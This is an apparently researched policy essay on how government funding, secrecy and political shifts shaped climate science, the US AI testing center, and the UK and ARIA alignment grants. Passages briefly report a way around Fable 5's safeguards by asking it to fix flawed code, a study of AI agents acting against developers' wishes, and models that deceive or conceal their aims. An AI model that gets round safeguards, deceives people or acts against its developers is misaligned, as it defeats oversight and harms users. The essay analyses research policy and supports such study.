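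The letter to Anthropic, like the 1978 secrecy order on George Davida's encryption device, did not explain the specific danger. Anthropic believed the government had learned that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround. A senior official instead blamed the company's response to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented any harm.

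The order did not stop anyone from publishing a paper, but outside researchers running experiments on either model had to stop or switch to another one. Taken literally, it also covered the British staff of AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. American employees of Anthropic could presumably carry on. As with the wartime patents, people with permission lost less than those without it.

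### What a company withholds

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment, though no government had ordered it to. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and accepted no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because AI was helping with the research.

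METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it. Outside experts could be especially useful in interpreting such evidence, but they would need to see it.

The public version of an earlier Anthropic risk report gave readers little idea of how close AI was to doubling the speed of the company's research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version said in August that AI was speeding up the research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of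 catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public wording was accurate if the central estimate was right.

Anthropic said it wanted to keep rivals from moving faster. That may be a good safety reason for secrecy, especially for a company whose chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. It is also a good commercial reason for a company about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. The Corson panel would probably have recognized the argument, since a method for speeding up AI research is the sort of know-how it thought worth protecting. But the panel meant its tests for governments, and a private company does not have to apply them.

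METR gave readers some protection by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table resembles the record of restrictions that the Corson panel wanted from the government.

Companies do not always withhold this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR study of the danger that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment covered how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why, information that would have been valuable to its rivals.

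## What happens when the funding government changes its mind?

A government that pays for research can lose interest in it or come to dislike it. This has happened to American climate scientists twice, first in 1981 and again since late 2025. Many programs need longer than a four-year presidential term to produce anything useful. The federal center that tests AI models has kept its funding but changed in other ways.

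### Three years of carbon dioxide research

In March 1975 Michael MacCracken, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote to a colleague that the federal energy agency was paying too little attention to carbon dioxide. After several energy crises, officials wanted the country to rely on its own coal for the next century. Atmospheric CO2 had already risen from 290 parts per million in the 1800s to 325. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 1970s*, MacCracken's letter helped start the Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment program, which the Department of Energy ran from 1978 to 1981.

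The scientists first had to persuade the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. Four months after Jimmy Carter took office in 1977, James Liverman of the energy agency wrote to Hugh Loweth, a director at the budget office. Liverman opened and closed his letter with what was at stake and described the research in the middle. He said scientists thought rising CO2 could well be the most serious effect people were having on the global environment. He also argued that the program would give policymakers the facts they needed to decide about fossil fuels. By late 1978 the budget office had agreed.

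Lester Machta, one of the planners, divided the work into five parts:

1. the carbon cycle, or how carbon moves between the air, the oceans and living things
2. climate modeling
3. the effects of more CO2
4. social and economic studies
5. amelioration, or ways to reduce the harm

Each part was meant to build on the ones before it. Researchers who understood the carbon cycle could improve the models, and better models would help them predict the effects.

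The program's supporters relied heavily on scientific uncertainty to justify it. In 1980 the geochemist Wallace Broecker told Senator Paul Tsongas that CO2 should not yet affect energy policy, but that the government should do all it could to learn what a world with much more CO2 would be like. Ronald Reagan had campaigned on cutting the Energy Department's budget, and in 1981 his officials treated the same uncertainty as a reason to stop funding the program.

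The cut came within months of Reagan's inauguration. David Burns, who helped lead climate work at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, learned that the program could not fund any part of his group's latest proposal. He called David Slade, the program's manager, who replied with a prepared statement that explained little. Burns then called Slade's colleagues and came to believe that officials were keeping the reasons secret. He wrote to the oceanographer Roger Revelle, "It is the suddenness that affects our own work most severely." Two months later Al Gore, a congressman and former student of Revelle's, held a hearing on the cuts, but it did not save the program.

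The American Institute of Physics concludes that the cuts left the program with little progress on the economic and social consequences of climate change. This was partly because Machta's plan put the social and economic studies fourth, so three years gave them little time to benefit from the earlier work. Modeling also had other sources of support. NOAA, the government's ocean and atmosphere agency, was one of the world's chief funders of basic climate studies, and one of its laboratories built some of the most important climate models. The social and economic studies seem to have had no comparable support.

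This account relies on the papers of William Elliott, an atmospheric scientist who worked closely on the program, so it mostly reflects the scientists' side. But Elliott wrote in his journal that his politics were closer to Reagan's than to Carter's, which makes it harder to dismiss his view as partisan.

### The plan to break up NCAR

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), in Boulder, Colorado, has relied on the National Science Foundation (NSF) since 1960. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit group of 129 colleges and universities, runs it. NCAR also has a supercomputing center in Wyoming, which costs UCAR nearly $30 million a year. In a single year, 3,752 researchers from more than 400 institutions used that center, according to the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*. NOAA, the Air Force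 and the Navy also use its weather modeling.

On December 16, 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, announced on social media that the NSF would break up NCAR. Nobody had told NCAR or UCAR beforehand.

The government gave several reasons, some only in private. Vought called NCAR a source of "climate alarmism", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Trump administration’s targeting of Colorado climate research lab*. The National Science Foundation's *Dear Colleague Letter* instead asked the public in January 2026 for proposals to run NCAR's facilities efficiently and cost-effectively. The agency promised to keep supporting weather modeling and space weather forecasts. But in internal emails, budget officials discussed "taking action against" climate change research at two NCAR units, according to FYI, a science policy news service. In other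 internal messages, officials objected to UCAR's diversity programs.

Opponents thought the plan was politically motivated. Scientists at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called it an attack on science that served the White House. Some thought the administration was punishing Colorado, whose governor had refused to release Tina Peters, a former county clerk imprisoned for crimes connected with the 2020 election. President Trump attacked the governor over the case the day before Vought's announcement. A senior White House official then said that Coloradans might be better served by a governor who wanted to work with Trump.

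The Colorado dispute may explain the timing, but probably not the whole plan. On November 19, almost a month before Trump's attack, budget staff had drafted a memo about breaking up NCAR. The emails fit Vought's public complaint about climate research better than they fit the NSF's stated interest in efficiency.

The NSF gave the public until March 13 to comment, but on February 12 it informed NCAR by letter that it had decided to transfer the supercomputing center to another operator. In the letter, it also barred NCAR and UCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without its approval. When UCAR's leaders asked an NSF official for the reason at a meeting in March, he replied, "Because NSF has said so."

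UCAR sued on March 16. The NSF argued that it had not made a final decision, that people could have misinterpreted its officials' statements, and that no new operator had yet sent a proposal it could act on. On June 1 Judge R. Brooke Jackson rejected these arguments and temporarily blocked the transfer. He found that the transfer was likely illegal because the NSF had not explained it and had ignored its own deadline for comments. The agency had received about 2,500 responses and admitted that it had not yet properly considered them. Jackson thought retaliation against Colorado had probably played some part, but his decision did not depend on that.

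The order protects only the supercomputing center, and only while the case continues. It also came too late to prevent some of the harm. Zhang (2026), in *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*, reports that UCAR had lost eight people who worked directly with the center's computers and 16 from its other laboratories and facilities. Four of the eight cited uncertainty about the organization's future. UCAR had about 60 people running the center full-time, and new staff need months or years of training. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*, adds that NCAR had paused several critical projects and that some of its equipment was up for sale.

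More lawsuits followed. *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Environmental Defense Fund sued in August, arguing that the administration had no authority to close NCAR. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NSF, White House Sued for Refusing to Release Records* describes a separate suit by the two groups to obtain records of the plan.

UCAR was still managing NCAR on October 21, according to *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU* (Merket, 2026). Everette Joseph's last day as NCAR's director was November 13. *Demand Transparency from UCAR on the Dismissal of NCAR Director* (2026), an online petition, argues that UCAR forced him out and notes that his contract ran until 2029. The petition gives only his supporters' side and blames UCAR's leaders, not the government.

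### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. In 2026 it became CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

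In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director as well. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI, whose models the center might test, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

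In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, a technology news site. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. In November two former officials said the government had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reports. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

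A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a warning about a dangerous model helps little if it never reaches anyone who can act on it. But the center could advise the president and still publish its results. If it only advises him, outside researchers learn nothing from its tests, and Congress has to rely on the White House's account of what they found.

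The center also has a role in the government's testing of the most advanced AI models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The administration has refused to release information about how the framework works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). It also hasn't said how it will monitor a voluntary safety pact that Trump asked AI companies to join in September.

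Some secrecy about testing makes sense. A company that knew the exact questions could train its model to answer them, and a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information. Those reasons do not justify hiding who runs the tests, what happens when a model fails, or whether a company can appeal.

### What softened the shocks

The three cases differ in what the government changed and in what was left.

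| | Energy Department program | NCAR | AI testing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government changed | cut the funding | planned to split up the institution | changed its leadership and reporting, and stopped its public reports |
| What limited the damage | other agencies paid for climate modeling | a court blocked one transfer | testing continues, but outsiders can see little of it |
| Clearest loss | economic and social research | experienced staff | public information about AI models |

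Having several funders helped climate modelers in 1976, when the Pentagon ended its Nile Blue climate program, and again in 1981. How much it helps depends on whether the funders decide independently. Suppose a field has three public funders, and each has a one in ten chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a thousand, although the chance of losing at least one is about 27 percent. If one budget office decides for all three, the chance of losing them all rises to one in ten.

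American agencies are somewhere in between, since each has its own priorities but all answer to the same president. When the White House turned against NCAR, a NOAA document suggested moving some of its work to "better-aligned university programs", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Documents Show Real Reason Why the White House Wants to Break Up*. An independent board of scientists and other experts once gave the NSF some protection. CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026) reports that the administration fired all 22 members, according to one of them. A field would be safer with funding from several governments than from several agencies of one government, because the governments' elections rarely all go the same way.

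Work is also easier to rescue if people outside the government already have the data and know how to use them. NOAA withdrew its core support for the Arctic Report Card, a yearly scientific assessment of the warming Arctic. CIRES's *2026 Arctic Report Card finds critical support from strategic partners* (2026) announces that the assessment will continue with help from the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society. The Report Card's editors worked at universities, and an international Arctic monitoring program was already organizing its scientific review. It also had help from climate.us, a website that emerged as the government's climate.gov effectively closed.

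Keeping a yearly report going after a government stops funding it costs far less than keeping a supercomputer running. But no one else can continue even a small project if only the government has the results. If CAISI closed tomorrow, a university could repeat some of its published tests on newer models, but it could not continue a series of tests that the center had never released.

A long grant protected NCAR less than one might expect. The NSF had renewed UCAR's agreement to run the center through 2028, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Submits Comments Imploring Preservation of National Center for Atmospheric Research* notes. But the agreements let the NSF order UCAR to hand over the supercomputing center. Employees began to leave before anyone had taken it over, because they could not trust their jobs to an agreement the NSF was trying to undo. The notice a funder must give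 may matter as much as the length of the grant. A two-year grant with a guaranteed final year would at least let a laboratory finish its experiments and give its staff time to find work.

Funding set by law is harder to take away. A 1974 law requires a president to get Congress's approval to cancel funds it has appropriated. But Congress often gives an agency a large sum and lets it choose the recipients, so the agency can drop one laboratory without returning any money. The NSF proposed to change who ran NCAR's supercomputing center, and a fixed budget alone would not have stopped that change.

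The law that helped UCAR requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, but its protection is also limited. Jackson acknowledged that the NSF might have reached the same decision if it had considered the comments, and a better explanation could make a similar transfer lawful. Two dozen people had also left by the time he ruled, and a court can't make them come back.

### Private funders change their minds too

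Defenders of public funding can reply that private funders are no more dependable. The FTX Future Fund made large grants for AI safety in 2022, but it collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed it. Some researchers lost money it had promised them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team the following May, after both of the team's leaders had left.

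Researchers also have fewer ways to challenge a private funder. UCAR could sue the NSF for failing to explain itself, and the lawsuit made internal government memos public. If Coefficient Giving did not renew its grant to Resolution, it would not owe anyone a public explanation. Neither would an AI company that closed an alignment team.

A foundation that dislikes a line of research can stop paying for it, but unlike a government, it can't direct other funders to do the same or impose export controls on the researchers. Government funding is easier to defend in court than foundation funding. But a president has influence over nearly all federal science agencies at once, so a researcher who loses political favor can lose more than one grant.

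The strongest reason to want both government and private funding is that they tend to disappear at different times. A crash in AI shares could shrink both the philanthropic money that comes from AI wealth and the companies' own research budgets at once. Government grants depend more on elections and budget disputes, though a severe crash would also reduce tax revenue. If foundations abandon a topic as soon as a government starts to pay for it, researchers are back to depending on a single source of funding.

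## What do governments already pay alignment researchers to do?

Britain has gone further than most governments in paying for alignment research, and has tried two methods. The AI Security Institute (AISI) invited researchers worldwide to propose projects and chose which to fund. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky long-term research, started with the idea that mathematics could guarantee an AI system's safety and paid teams to develop it. Canada and Australia have joined the British effort. The White House has called for research on interpretability and control.

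### The list of topics

When AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025, it published a list of topics it wanted to fund. It arranged them by discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most experimental, so an economist could find the relevant questions without learning the field's vocabulary. AISI's *Learning Theory*, for example, covers how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations. A model can do well in training and still act unsafely when someone tries to trick it or when human supervision fails.

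Some topics came with detailed subproblems and reading, and others with much less. AISI's *Our priority research areas* tells applicants not to treat the difference in detail as a ranking, because much of it reflects what the institute's staff and their collaborators had worked on so far. The version the Alignment Project posted for alignment researchers gives the example that many of the questions concern scalable oversight and debate.

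Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that a person who could not find the right answer alone can still recognize a lie once an opponent has pointed it out. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the list appeared, proposed the method with two colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took a government job. Debate got onto the government's list of priorities largely because the government had hired people who worked on it.

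The US Navy steered oceanographers toward problems that mattered to submarine captains. AISI's list looks more like the interests of one group of alignment researchers who happened to work for a government. They may well have chosen better topics than a ministry would have, but their preferences had more influence once they had grants to give. Applicants could reasonably guess that a proposal on debate would go to reviewers who knew the subject well.

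AISI tried to limit this effect by deliberately choosing areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, promising to fill in the thinner topics later, and accepting proposals on topics outside the list. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a forum post from the time, called the list "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

Seven outside advisers also guide the program. AISI reports that two of them, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, endorsed the program specifically for seeking provable guarantees. Goldwasser helped write a precise mathematical definition of secure encryption that reorganized her field and that many later cryptographers built on.

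### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants began with a short proposal. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed them 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. Research sponsors, who were AISI staff, judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could do the work.

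Each shortlisted applicant then spent about a month improving the proposal with a sponsor, who could advise on the question, the methods and the budget. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors did not sit on the final assessment panel, so they could not argue for projects they had advised on. A selection board made the decisions. UK AISI gives the numbers at each stage, so we can work out the success rates.

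| Stage | Who judged | Proposals considered | Proposals that passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short proposal | AISI's research sponsors | over 800 | 101 | about 1 in 8 |
| Full proposal | a separate panel and a board | 101 | 60 | about 3 in 5 |

About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came at the first stage. The independent panel chose among proposals that AISI's staff had already selected and helped to write. If AISI kept to its published timetable, the staff had to judge more than 800 proposals in the week between the September 10 deadline and the first results.

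The sponsors were less likely than a general science panel to reward a polished proposal that had little to do with alignment. But a good idea that no sponsor understood would probably have failed early, and AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback.

The program's private backers could also have some influence, although OpenAI has disclaimed any. AISI's *How to apply* states that each funder may score proposals by its own criteria.

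The applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners were in eight countries, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Their fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are adapting the theory of how rules and information affect people's choices. Designers can make an AI system remember some things and forget others, which they cannot do with an employee. The two economists want to know how designers could use this to steer the system's behavior.

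At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a second project there, led by the statistician John Duchi, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant for a system it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to pursue as few goals as possible, to make deception less likely. Bengio is also one of the program's seven advisers. AISI says it considered conflicts of interest from the first stage, and advising on a program's direction does not necessarily mean choosing its grants.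 But the field is so small that many of the people best qualified to advise a funder will also seek grants from it.

### What grantees agree to

AISI told applicants that it would decide any publication restrictions case by case, depending on who was paying and for what, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Ordinary grants would generally follow standard reporting rules. For-profit companies could receive venture capital instead, and AISI warned that those projects might face extra limits to protect commercial or sensitive information. Some of the tightest restrictions in a government-led program could therefore come from private investors.

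DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* sets the terms for projects that the British science department funds directly. Researchers own their results, but the government gets a permanent, free license to use them, publish them and pass them on to others. The agreement's definition of confidential information includes information that the two sides develop during the project. If that covered the findings, it would conflict with the program's rules, under which research papers can be final products and applicants are asked how they will share their findings. A university lawyer might want this settled in writing, but AISI says the agreement is not negotiable.

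A case-by-case rule is less predictable than the 60-day review in Leonard Adleman's NSF grant, since Adleman knew the limits in advance. A limit on publication could also subject American grantees' work to export rules.

Researchers also report every month during the project and are normally paid afterward, which is harder for a small nonprofit than for a university with cash reserves. DSIT can suspend a grant or demand repayment if it thinks progress is unsatisfactory, or if an employee of the institution brings the department into disrepute. Such clauses are usually meant for fraud and scandal, but a cautious researcher might wonder whether a finding that embarrasses the government would count.

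Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), which the department shortened from the three months in its usual terms. AISI also recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the program as a whole. Judging by Myers and Tham's survey, such short grants may discourage tenured professors from the risky theoretical work that AISI hoped to attract.

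### Safety, security and the missing second round

AISI was founded as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name on February 14, 2025. The government said at the time that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The Alignment Project opened five months later and put its two main questions in similar terms: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Control researchers work on the first question, and most other alignment researchers work on the second. In the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, technology secretary Peter Kyle spoke of safeguarding national security. The announcement also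 presented alignment as a way to remove a barrier to AI adoption.

The security language seems to have excluded very little in this round. AISI told applicants that they could study flattery and deception by models, that it had no preference between theory and experiment, and that it welcomed nontechnical proposals. The list of research areas included information theory and cognitive science, which a ministry that needed results for its security agencies would have been unlikely to choose. The wording may have helped officials defend spending on abstract research to colleagues who cared more about security.

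Security has had more effect on the rest of the budget. AISI's *Grants* says the Challenge Fund, for example, covers cyberattacks and other misuse of AI. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the government listed £621 million of AI spending in October 2026. About two-thirds of it, £415 million, went to four security programs, including a center for finding software vulnerabilities and a national cyber defense program. Little of that money would help explain why a model deceives people.

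When UK AISI announced its first 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. It had also encouraged rejected applicants to revise their proposals for a later round. By August, it was telling researchers that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who had spent months learning about alignment so she could reapply now had to wait, look for a private funder or return to her old subject.

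AISI gave no reason in its notice, but some of its alignment researchers had left by then. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that members of AISI's alignment team had joined people from Timaeus, an alignment research group, to found Resolution. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left for family reasons and that AISI had been his favorite job. These departures may have made a second round harder to run, since the first relied heavily on staff to judge and coach applicants.

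The departing researchers took some of their ideas with them. Resolution favors mathematical theory because theory can show which directions of automated research are worth pursuing, and argues that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed an alignment team role leading work on the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them. One vacancy is weak evidence of a new direction, but an agenda that depended on its staff's interests could easily change when the staff changed.

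### ARIA's bet on proof

ARIA announced its program, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. At the start, it wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether other AI agents were safe to use in settings such as power grids. The gatekeeper would rely on three things:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the setting can change
- a specification, which states what must never happen
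- a proof certificate, which is an argument, easy for a computer to check, that the agent will meet the specification in that world model

Suppose, for example, that an AI system controls a valve that fills a 100-liter tank. In the world model, water enters at up to 3 liters a second. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. The system checks the level once a second and closes the valve if the tank holds 95 liters or more. If the valve is open after a check, the tank held less than 95 liters, so it will hold less than 98 at the next check. The tank therefore cannot overflow, and nobody needs to understand how the AI system works to be sure of it.

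But the proof is reliable only if the world model is accurate. If water can really enter at 6 liters a second, the level could rise from just under 95 to almost 101 before the next check. Engineers can measure the flow through a valve, but it would be much harder to write an accurate world model for an AI agent that negotiates with people or writes software for them, and harder still to list everything the agent must never do.

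ARIA has since changed its aim. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a program that will use "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical systems, including computer networks and the machinery they control. The program was originally meant to check AI agents, but it will now use them to do much of the checking. This work could make society more resilient to attacks by people or AI, but it does less to show whether an advanced AI system will do what its users intend. In the fall of 2026, the program was inviting new proposals on cybersecurity.

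The change may be sensible, because AI systems have become extremely good at writing proofs that computers can check, and many critical systems need better protection now. Still, at least seven of the program's theory projects have closed, including one on the learning theory of AI safety, which was among the closest to alignment. Some may have finished as planned. Several active projects study the mathematics of describing uncertain systems, which other funders might consider too far from any product.

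ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Agreement* bars researchers from changing a project's activities without written permission, which is a drawback when they find something unexpected. Gilbert Plass did his greenhouse calculations as a sideline to research the Navy was funding. An ARIA grantee might get permission for a similar sideline, but she would have to ask first.

### The United States, Canada and Australia

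The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan noted that even the developers of advanced AI systems could not fully explain why a model produced a particular output, which made the systems hard to trust in defense and other work where lives were at stake. It recommended that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, together with the NSF and the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It also recommended making these subjects priorities in the national plan for AI research and holding events where academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

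Britain launched the Alignment Project a week later. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* treated the two announcements as official recognition that alignment was urgent. The American plan named the research subjects more directly than many safety researchers had expected from an administration that had just dropped "safety" from the testing center's name. But it gave them no budget and put a mission agency in charge.

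Related American programs predate the plan, so they are not evidence that it changed anything. In 2023 the NSF and Coefficient Giving began jointly funding university research on the safety of systems that learn from data. DARPA's AI Quantified program, which began in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. DARPA and ARIA separately became interested in guarantees, probably because officials who must approve a system want stronger assurance than a good test score.

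The Canadian government created its own AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of that money pays for academic research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. The institute and CIFAR both back the Alignment Project, which Australia's institute joined later. A joint program gives a smaller government expert reviewers and a worldwide pool of applicants that it could not easily assemble alone, but the government also adopts a research list written largely in London.

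### Do government grants cost more than they bring?

Some people in the alignment community think the field should avoid government grants, and their objections mostly concern the NSF. They argue that alignment already has plenty of money, so public grants would add little. They report that people they know who took such grants regretted it because the funding pulled their research away from what mattered. They also expect government money to attract newcomers who care more about the grants than the problem. Some worry that prestigious government research on dangerous AI could encourage countries to race to build it.

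Whether alignment has enough money depends on the year and on which researchers need it. Transformer found that Coefficient Giving spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, a much narrower category than AI safety as a whole. The original £15 million Alignment Project, worth about $20 million, was a large addition to that. Philanthropic funding has since grown so much that the argument that alignment already has enough money is stronger now. But an economist at a university may never have met anyone at a large AI safety foundation, so a public call for proposals may be her easiest way to get funding.

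The reports of regret deserve some weight, since grantees rarely criticize their funders in public. But they are secondhand and lack details, so nobody can tell whether the trouble came from paperwork, reviewers who did not understand the work, or pressure to change topics, each of which would need a different remedy.

If each of 800 short proposals took three days and each of 101 full proposals took 20, writing them would have taken about 4,400 working days, or 74 for each grant awarded. At £500 a day, that is £37,000 per grant, about 8 percent of the average award of £450,000. Monthly reports would add to this. The cost is too small to make the grants worthless, so if they do more harm than good, the reason must be their effect on what people study.

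Critics often cite nanotechnology as a warning. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the word in the 1980s to describe machines that would build things atom by atom. After the US government started a large nanotechnology program in 2000, most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, and Drexler has long complained that researchers used the name for work that ignored his original goal. His opponents, including the Nobel Prize–winning chemist Richard Smalley, thought such machines were physically impossible. If they were right, the government avoided wasting a lot of money by funding other work.

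The same could happen to alignment. AISI invited people who had never considered the subject, and a computer scientist could describe almost any work on reliable software as alignment. The Alignment Project had some protection because its sponsors knew the field and could reject proposals that only used its vocabulary. A program run by generalists would have less protection. The fear of a race is harder to assess, though governments have many stronger reasons to compete over AI than a few academic grants.

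### Early effects

The Alignment Project has already drawn economists, statisticians and mathematicians into alignment research, at least for the length of a grant. AISI also brought together many of the people who later founded Resolution, so the largest philanthropic grant in the field now supports a team that a government helped form.

It is too early to know whether the newcomers will stay. Most projects were planned to last between six months and two years, and the scientists in Myers's study gradually moved back toward their old topics within about five years. It is also unclear what the grantees would otherwise have worked on, or whether any funder will use its power to restrict a paper.

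AISI could follow its grant winners and the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not get grants, and after five years compare how many were still working on alignment, what they had published and who was paying them. Both groups passed the same first review and got the same kind of coaching. The comparison would be imperfect, because the panel presumably picked the stronger proposals. It would help to compare researchers whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff, since they probably differed very little.

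## Would state money and secrecy help or distort interpretability?

In 2025, the White House called for a government interpretability program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA had already run a program from 2017 to 2021 on a related problem, getting AI systems to explain their decisions. IARPA, the equivalent agency for American intelligence, had paid researchers to find sabotage hidden inside AI models. Both programs were largely open, so they are better evidence about the effects of government money than about those of secrecy.

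### Explanations for an analyst

DARPA designed its explainable AI program for people who use AI systems rather than people who study them. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of an intelligence analyst whose software recommends investigating some activity. The analyst needs to know why before deciding whether to follow the recommendation.

DARPA suggested three ways to explain a model's outputs. Researchers could change how a neural network learns, so that its parts correspond to things people can name. They could use a kind of model that is easier to follow. Or they could fit a simpler model to how the original model's outputs change with its inputs. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016)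 to expect about $800,000 to $2 million a year for each team, which would come to $35 million to $88 million for eleven teams over four years.

DARPA judged the explanations by their effect on users. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the tests measured whether people were satisfied with an explanation, could predict what the system would do, did their work better, and trusted the system only when they should. Experimenters compared people who saw full explanations with people who saw partial ones or none.

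An explanation could do well on these tests and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a classifier identifies aircraft mainly from the runway behind them, but the explanation cites wing shape. An analyst who believes it will still predict the classifier's answers well until she sees an aircraft on an unusual background. Evaluators could catch this error by testing unusual cases. But DARPA told bidders that an explanation didn't have to persuade the user it was correct, "just provide an understandable rationale for the machine's decision."

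By mid-2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the program's studies, most of them without supervision. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's slides on the results, Turek reports that people preferred AI systems with explanations. The explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. Some took so much effort to understand that they could hinder people's work.

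These findings about people are useful, but they reveal little about what happens inside a model. Interpretability researchers today try to find which parts of a model produce a behavior, and check their answer by switching off or altering those parts. Some hope to catch a model that conceals its aims, and for that purpose a convincing but false explanation is worse than none. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), an outside review, found that explainable AI research had largely focused on the reasons for specific decisions and explanations after the fact.

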